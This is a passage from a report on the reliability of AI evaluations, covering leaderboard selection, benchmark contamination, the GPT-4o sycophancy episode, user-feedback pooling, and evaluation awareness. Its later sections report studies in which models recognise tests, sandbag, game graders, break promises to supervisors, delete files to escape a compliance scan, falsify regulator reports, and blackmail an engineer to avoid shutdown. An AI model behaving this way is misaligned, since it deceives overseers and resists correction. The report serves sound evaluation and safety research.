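The method would report 84% for a version that scores 84% on the open set and 82% on the hidden one. For a version that scores 90% and 81%, it might report 81.4% and use up an alarm. Dwork and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with random labels, where no classifier could truly do better than 50%. An analyst who repeatedly consulted an ordinary holdout got a reported accuracy of more than 60%, while the protected holdout gave about 50%.

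The method suits large tests better than small ones. With only 300 hidden questions, chance alone will fairly often produce a 4-point gap and waste an alarm. Large language models can also memorise the open set if developers train on it, and then every submission sets off an alarm. A developer with a small test is better off using one set of questions to choose between versions and saving another for the final decision.

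### Chatbot Arena and Meta's 27 versions

Selection became a public controversy in 2025 because of Chatbot Arena, then the best-known ranking of language models. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, much as chess organisations rate players. Visitors submit new requests every day, so a developer cannot simply train on them in advance.

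However, the site let some developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish a score only for the one they chose. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

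To estimate how much this helped, they entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is ordinary chance variation. If that margin is the usual 95% interval, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points above its true level. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

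Llama 4 also raised a more basic problem, because Meta released a different version of its Maverick model from the one it had entered in the ranking. The entered version, an experimental one tuned for conversation, reached second place. The public version ranked 32nd when the site's operators tested it. A company that chose Maverick for its second-place ranking would have downloaded a different version from the one voters had rated.

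Private testing also gave developers more of the visitors' requests, which they could train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefit on other tasks. Singh and colleagues asked Arena's operators to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three.

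LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the bias from selection "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. LMArena said that all developers could test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the winning version's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 votes after release.

The operators are right about luck, because new votes gradually outweigh a lucky start. But their rule exempted a developer with exactly ten versions, and if all ten were equally good, the winner's score would start 1.54 standard errors too high on average. New votes also cannot correct for a version that really pleases Arena's visitors more but is no better at other work. The programmer Simon Willison added that the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how well developers were doing, and that hiding them encouraged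 developers to game the ranking.

The operators later tightened their policy. By April 2026 the site, renamed Arena, labelled an unreleased model's score as preliminary and required the developer to commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks of the score.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Public coding tests had meanwhile become a standard part of release announcements. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published this set in August 2024, after software engineers had removed faulty tasks from an older, larger set. OpenAI also used such tests to track abilities covered by its Preparedness Framework.

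On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave contamination as one reason. Researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes. Gemini recited parts of one problem and the exact lines of its fix when given only the task's identification number.

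The other reason was faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 tries, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so they rejected fixes that worked. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI had picked tasks that models struggled with. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full 500. If a model without prior knowledge of the tasks would fail all of the faulty ones, it could score at most about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

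The two faults also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that setting, but the task did not mention it.

For a release decision, it matters whether a test's scores are too high or too low. An inflated score on a test of dangerous skills may lead a developer to add safeguards that the model does not need. A test that rejects correct answers is worse, because it could leave a dangerous model below the threshold for safeguards. On tests of good behaviour, inflated scores are the greater risk, because a model that has memorised the approved answers will look safer than it is.

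OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark in which it had found less contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for experienced programmers to write benchmarks specifically for AI models, because bug reports and tests from real projects were not meant for evaluating them.

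### Humanity's First Exam

Even a test with no leaked questions can hide unreliable behaviour if each question is asked only once and the results are reported as an average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to measure how consistently models answer easy questions. The test, which Google published on 24 November 2026, has 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

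The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. With up to four tries they reached 100%, so they could answer the questions but not reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

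The gap matters most for models that work without supervision. If a model gets each step of a ten-step job right 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will finish the job without an error only 74% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so their figures do not predict error rates in ordinary use. But any developer can use the method in its own private tests by asking each question several times, in several wordings, and counting how many questions the model answers correctly every time.

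### Checking a test that outsiders cannot read

Outsiders have to take the owner's word for a private test's questions, its grading and who has had access. This has been a problem with FrontierMath. Besides the dispute over access, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the organisation fixed errors affecting 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Outsiders had been comparing models on these problems for more than a year with almost no chance of spotting the mistakes. But publishing a test does not guarantee that anyone will check it. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI reported the results of its audit.

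One response to leaked questions is to have a third party keep the questions and run the test. Epoch AI is free to publish FrontierMath results for any model, and it holds out some questions from its funder so that it can check the funder's models too. This approach requires the third party to disclose who pays it and who has seen which questions, and the developer to give it access to the model. Some laws now address that access.

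The owner can also publish the questions later. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95% on it. They also kept a few finished problems in reserve, in case the others leaked through the hosted models they had tested. Critics can then check old scores, but too late to affect the releases that relied on them. An owner that publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions on the day of the test can at least prove later that nobody has changed them.

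Publishing a sample of a test's questions lets outsiders check them straight away. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their questions, and Epoch AI published 12 FrontierMath problems. Even 12 can be enough to expose widespread errors. If 42% of the problems in a test are faulty, a random sample of 12 will contain at least one faulty problem more than 99% of the time. This check requires the owner to draw the sample at random and experts to work through it carefully. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found a mistake in one of its public problems in January 2026, after several models had correctly solved the problem as misstated. Epoch AI released the full set of corrections almost five months later.

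## 2025: faults that passed the tests and were found by users

Private and refreshed tests keep leaked questions from inflating a score, but they measure only what their designers thought to include. In 2025, users were the first to notice two faults that testing had missed. In April, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that did well in testing but flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In August, Anthropic's models began giving worse answers because of bugs that its evaluations did not detect.

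### How flattery passed OpenAI's review

The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

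The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a model by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals (for correctness and safety, for example), and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

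The candidate then went through four kinds of review. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. But none of the tests that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. A model can flatter people and still solve equations, so the other scores did not reveal the problem.

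The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Sycophancy harms well-meaning users, often over a long conversation. OpenAI had tests for invented facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and others keep the old one. It compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A version that staff called HH performed best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. People probably did like HH. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, and those ratings were among the measures in the A/B test, so a good result showed that the training had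 worked but not that the model had improved.

Only the hands-on testing, which staff called a "vibe check", picked up the problem, and accounts differ on how clearly it did. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

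OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting evaluation and A/B test results outweigh the vibe checks. A developer that stopped every update because a tester felt uneasy would release very little, but this suspicion would have been easy to check. Comparing the old and new models' replies to a few hundred prompts that presented bad ideas would probably have settled it.

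### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints began at once, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

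OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to let volunteers try some models before launch, and to describe known limitations even when an update seemed small. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. This last promise matters most because it could stop faults for which nobody has yet written a test, as well as a repeat of the sycophancy that the new tests are meant to catch.

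### Anthropic's three bugs

A model's responses can also get worse without any change to its weights. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it directly and through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline in Claude's responses in August and September 2025 to three overlapping bugs in this infrastructure.

| Bug | Period in 2025 | What went wrong | Models affected |
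|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September | Short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and code contained obvious errors | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Faulty word selection | Late August to 12 September | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

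The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. This figure is much higher than the share of requests because each person sends many messages. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated problems while others saw nothing unusual.

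A fault that affects so few requests hardly changes a test score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, and misrouting cuts that to 60% for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the expected score falls by 0.16 points. Even at 16%, the score falls by only 3.2 points, less than twice the standard error of 1.8. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, which made the fault even harder to detect.

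Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month, as the reports became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine traffic change. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports pointed to no single cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The word-selection bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

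Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguished a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use. It also added checks for unexpected characters and began work on tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy.

### Claude Code in 2026

Those measures did not prevent a similar episode the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, again found three causes, this time in the software and settings around the model.

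On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter delays, but it misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, so they would have seemed content from usage data alone. But users complained, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

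On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The program was supposed to delete it once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but it went on doing so at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use all missed the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

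On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, scores fell by 3% on one of a broader set of evaluations, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it.

Meanwhile, some users had gathered their own evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but a record like hers gives engineers a specific change to look for, unlike a general complaint that Claude feels worse.

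Anthropic said it was able to find the faults because people had submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples. It promised to have more staff use the public version of the program, to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

### What ratings reward

An A/B test assigns users to models at random, so both groups contain a similar mix of enthusiastic, angry and silent users. A large difference in their ratings is therefore probably due to the model, but random assignment cannot correct for anything the ratings leave out.

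In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart, or "Love" reaction, to only about 0.1% of its messages, often to end a conversation on a warm note. The hearts still carried some information, since users who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Han and colleagues built a model to predict the reactions, and its scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in reactions in A/B tests.

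They then used this predictor to train the chatbot. The version trained hardest on it received 28% more hearts in a live A/B test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much of this training could also make the model repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictor sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because people seldom send a heart after a refusal.

Users can also approve of conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations for those in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, or took over moral judgements or personal decisions. These conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not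 reflect their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Users apparently give lower ratings when they recognise the harm. The raters chose to give feedback, so they may not represent other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

Ratings from a single session can also be biased, because users' reactions change over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted some versions to behave like a friend and others to keep their distance. Participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but the gap was 4 points by the twentieth. Over the four weeks, participants became sadder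 about ending their conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the friendly versions. The chatbots brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health.

Companies often test for less time than that. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes seven-day A/B tests of Meta's social chatbots. If the trial by Kirk and colleagues had lasted seven days, it would have ended after five sessions, when the friendly versions still had most of their early lead and most of the growth in attachment had yet to happen.

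A/B tests also detect changes in popularity far more easily than rare harm. Suppose each group has 50,000 users and provides 10,000 ratings. If the share of positive ratings rises from 70% to 72%, the difference is about three times its standard error, which will look convincing. Suppose the new version also doubles the share of users who have a mental health crisis in a given week, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The developer can expect 5 cases in one group and 10 in the other, but a gap this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. With 500 million users, the same doubling would mean 50,000 more people in crisis every week. The developer will see the 15 cases in the test only if it counts crises separately, because thumbs-up ratings do not record them.

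### Feedback as training and as an alarm

These biases do the most damage when a developer trains on the feedback, because training pushes a model towards whatever earns approval, including flattery. The ratings also become much less useful as a test. Nie and colleagues saw this with the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot. A scoring model built from user traffic rated that version higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but engagement fell in the live test. The developers could therefore check the scoring model against the live test. OpenAI also had a second measure, the vibe check, but did not act on its results.

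User feedback can alert developers to faults even when it is biased. One person who describes a strange reply can reveal a fault that no test writer had imagined, even if that person is not a typical user. The developer then has to check whether the fault is real and how common it is.

A developer cannot tell how common a fault is from the number of complaints alone. If it receives 200 complaints, the fault has affected 20,000 people if one affected user in 100 complains, but two million if only one in 10,000 does. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, a study of feedback on software that writes up medical appointments. Health workers' reports revealed errors about medication and treatment, but the researchers could not work out the absolute level of risk from them.

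Public complaints are also biased towards whatever spreads online. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that sycophancy affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. A fault that affects only a small group, or that nobody would share, could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Pooling individual reports

Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic alternative called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report what happened to them, for example by submitting a conversation and a note. An administrator pools the reports over time and looks for patterns, some of which trigger an action such as an investigation or a rollback.

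The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The developer knows what it changed and can fix it, but it can ignore or hide the findings. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but it sees little beyond the reports and may struggle to pay for the work.

Dai and colleagues use two American systems to illustrate the value of pooling reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing those complaints together. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System monitors reports for unusual patterns and has revealed previously unsuspected side effects.

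Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out a statistical test for one such pattern, a group that suffers more harm than others. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. Suppose Hindi speakers make up 8% of an assistant's users but send 14% of the reports about bad replies. They are over-represented by a factor of 14/8 = 1.75. Perhaps they are just readier to complain, so the administrator has to assume a limit on that, for example that they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per bad reply as users in general. Then

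relative risk ≥ over-representation / reporting factor = 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4.

Hindi speakers would be getting bad replies at least 40% more often than the average user. This conclusion depends on the assumed 1.25, which the reports cannot confirm.

A small number of reports could also produce such a concentration by chance, and an administrator who checks after every new report will sooner or later see one. One version of the test accounts for this by treating the reports as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar for each group and bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are set so that the gambler can expect to make money only if the group's over-representation exceeds a chosen factor. If it does not, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 290 is at most 1 in 290. An administrator who watches 29 groups and raises an alarm when any group's dollar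 reaches 290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Dai and colleagues applied this method to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. With the factor set at 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports. Published studies identified young men as the most affected group only later. This was a favourable case, because the researchers already knew which side effect to examine. Reports about a chatbot would be more varied, and organised campaigns could distort them. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

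### From a complaint to a test case

A developer can turn a user's complaint into a test that stays useful after engineers fix the fault. For the cereal cafe complaint, it could write 200 prompts that each present a business plan with one serious flaw, and have a grader check whether the reply mentions the flaw. It should run the test on both the faulty model and an older one, because the test is useful only if their results differ. It should also keep some of the prompts out of training, to check whether the model can point out flaws in plans it wasn't trained on.

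Nie and colleagues report that Meta's chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English. The team collected training examples from failures in live traffic and corrected the scoring model used in training, which had favoured English replies to Hindi messages. On a deliberately hard set of test cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

### Whether a quick rollback is enough

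OpenAI repeated its 2023 view that real use reveals problems that tests miss, and gave changes in tone as an example. The April update gives this view some support. OpenAI recognised the fault within two days of completing the rollout and had removed the update by Tuesday. For most people the flattery was a brief annoyance, and a much longer test would also have delayed useful improvements.

But the model was still sycophantic after the rollback, which returned users to a version from late March called GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, a less validating model, became the default in August.

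They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it cannot account for all these cases. This kind of investigation also cannot establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. Still, a rollback cannot reverse a death, and harm that builds up over weeks of conversation can be well advanced before anyone recognises it.

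The users most at risk may also be the least likely to complain. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who were delighted with ChatGPT and believed that it understood them as nobody else had. These emails were one of the company's first warnings. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on false beliefs validated by Claude continued to hold them. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress at the time. It now looks for discussions of suicide and self-harm, so it no longer depends on users at risk to report problems.

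## From 2025: models that recognise tests, and tests that adapt to models

After the faults of 2025, developers tested more of their models' behaviour, such as whether the models flatter users, deceive them or sabotage their work. Evaluation awareness makes such tests harder to trust, and some models had begun to remark that they were being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, includes a trial in which a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion, then switching to the opposite one whenever the model added nuance. The third time, the model replied that people do not change their minds like that and that it suspected a test.

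### Three ways to measure awareness

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than its predecessors. On an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025), models scored up to 0.83 overall and up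 to 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. But the question may raise suspicion, and nobody has checked that models answer it honestly. All the models tested on transcripts from different sources judged real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 more lifelike than real sessions with other models, so a benchmark that mixes these sources partly measures which model wrote the transcript.

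Testers can instead search a model's replies and written reasoning for mentions of a test. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested, or refused because of that suspicion, about 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own scenarios on an early version and found such remarks in 16.6% of them, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. This method gives a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, since it can do so without writing that it has.

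These two measures can move in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests far more often than its predecessors, but it did no better than they had when the institute asked it to classify scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reverse happened with a later model. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but its rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen by almost four fifths.

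In the third approach, researchers search a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, for patterns that correspond to a concept such as "this is a test". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the activations of six open-weight models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the two kinds of prompt produce different activations, but not that the model recognised any particular prompt as a test.

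To reveal this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of tool for reading activations, all built on the original model, in which the symbol had no special meaning. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear, although the task was fairly easy because the model relied on conspicuous cues. It added the symbol to its answers to nearly every question from a well-known multiple-choice exam, but to only 5% of its answers to a standard set of harmful requests.

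### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Researchers can also use steering, which means changing the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. For example, they can subtract the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". Shifting the model's activations in the opposite direction to this difference should make the model treat its situation as real.

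Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios where a model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. The unaltered model mentioned a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed 14 directions in its internal activations, one at a time, that seemed related to tests or fiction. Each change made the model mention testing less often, and some also led it to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of the scenarios. Ten random directions produced no misbehaviour, so tampering alone probably didn't cause it.

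In one scenario, the model played an assistant that had been sharing a company's confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan was about to expose this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused to delete them. When Anthropic suppressed an internal direction representing the concept of testing, the model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its original refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken recognition of the test may have contributed to the refusal.

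Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same honeypots. Anthropic took some comfort that Sonnet 4.5 never did worse than this, even when altered. But Sonnet 4.5's worst result, 9%, is too close to 11% to tell apart with 100 scenarios, so test recognition could account for most of the newer model's improvement on this test. Because the 9% was the highest of 14 results, it also probably overstates the true rate.

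Results from two other sets of scenarios were more encouraging. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested every time and never misbehaved. Steering raised its rate of misbehaviour to a few percent, still far below Sonnet 4's rate of more than 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, and no amount of steering made it misbehave.

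Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the improvement but not all of it. It acknowledged a weakness in the experiment, which is that a direction chosen to represent "testing" may also represent something about ethics. If so, suppressing it would directly make the model behave less ethically, whether or not the model thought it was being tested.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

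A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that exists outside a scenario's story. They treat this as a separate question from whether the model behaves better because it knows it is in a safety test.

The simplest evidence on that question is a correlation. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that the model was sometimes more honest when its reasoning showed high awareness of being tested. But a crude scenario could lead a model both to say it is being tested and to refuse to misbehave, without one causing the other.

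*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to every prompt saying that the model was being evaluated. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost every model tested. This reduction suggests that the models had not already silently recognised the test, because the note would then have given them no new information.

Other results point to smaller effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing remarks about testing barely changed the answers of open-weight models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic reported that the model made such remarks much more often than earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects". Li and colleagues note that recognising a test could even make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A model might also deliberately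 do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make it look safer than it is.

Since the effect varies so much, developers have to measure it on their own tests, and the note from *Value Leakage* is an easy way to start. Suppose a model deceives users in 6% of scenarios without the note and 1% with it. Its honesty depends on whether it believes it is in a test, and the 6% is the more useful figure for the release decision. If the note makes no difference, the model may behave the same way everywhere, or it may have already recognised the test.

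### Training a model to please its grader

Recognising tests matters most if a model has learned to do whatever its grader rewards. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind GPT-4o's flattery, could teach this. A model whose goal is to help users and one that works out what the grader rewards will behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping users.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which capable models may treat as a trap. One copy learned that the grader preferred one way of writing a loop in code and the company's leadership preferred another. The second copy learned the opposite. If both copies follow the leadership, or ignore both preferences,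 the grader has no special influence on them. If each copy follows what it believes the grader prefers, the difference in their behaviour measures how strongly the grader's preference influences them.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and the company's leadership, but their preferences between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little.

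The team then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task then proved impossible to finish without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes the same pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known authority (the user, the grader or the leadership). On short coding tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

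A developer that tested only the late copy with a 9% rate would have seen a model that kept its promise 91% of the time. That score would have been accurate for situations in which the model expected a grader to reward honesty, but it would have badly misled anyone who planned to use the model where finishing the task seemed to be all that counted. The released o3 did have safety training, so these rates do not describe it. But more safety training does not necessarily solve the problem, because it also uses graders, and a model could learn what those graders reward.

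### Why the test must differ from the training

Anthropic met a related problem when it tried to stop a model from resorting to blackmail. In 2025 it had found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4. It measured the average rate of misbehaviour on three sets of honeypots, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

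| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar honeypots in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of honeypots, with replies that discuss ethics and values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these replies | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

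On this test, training on 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) of honeypots worked as well as training on the advice. But training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best on those audits too, although in its training examples a user faced the dilemma and the model only had to help.

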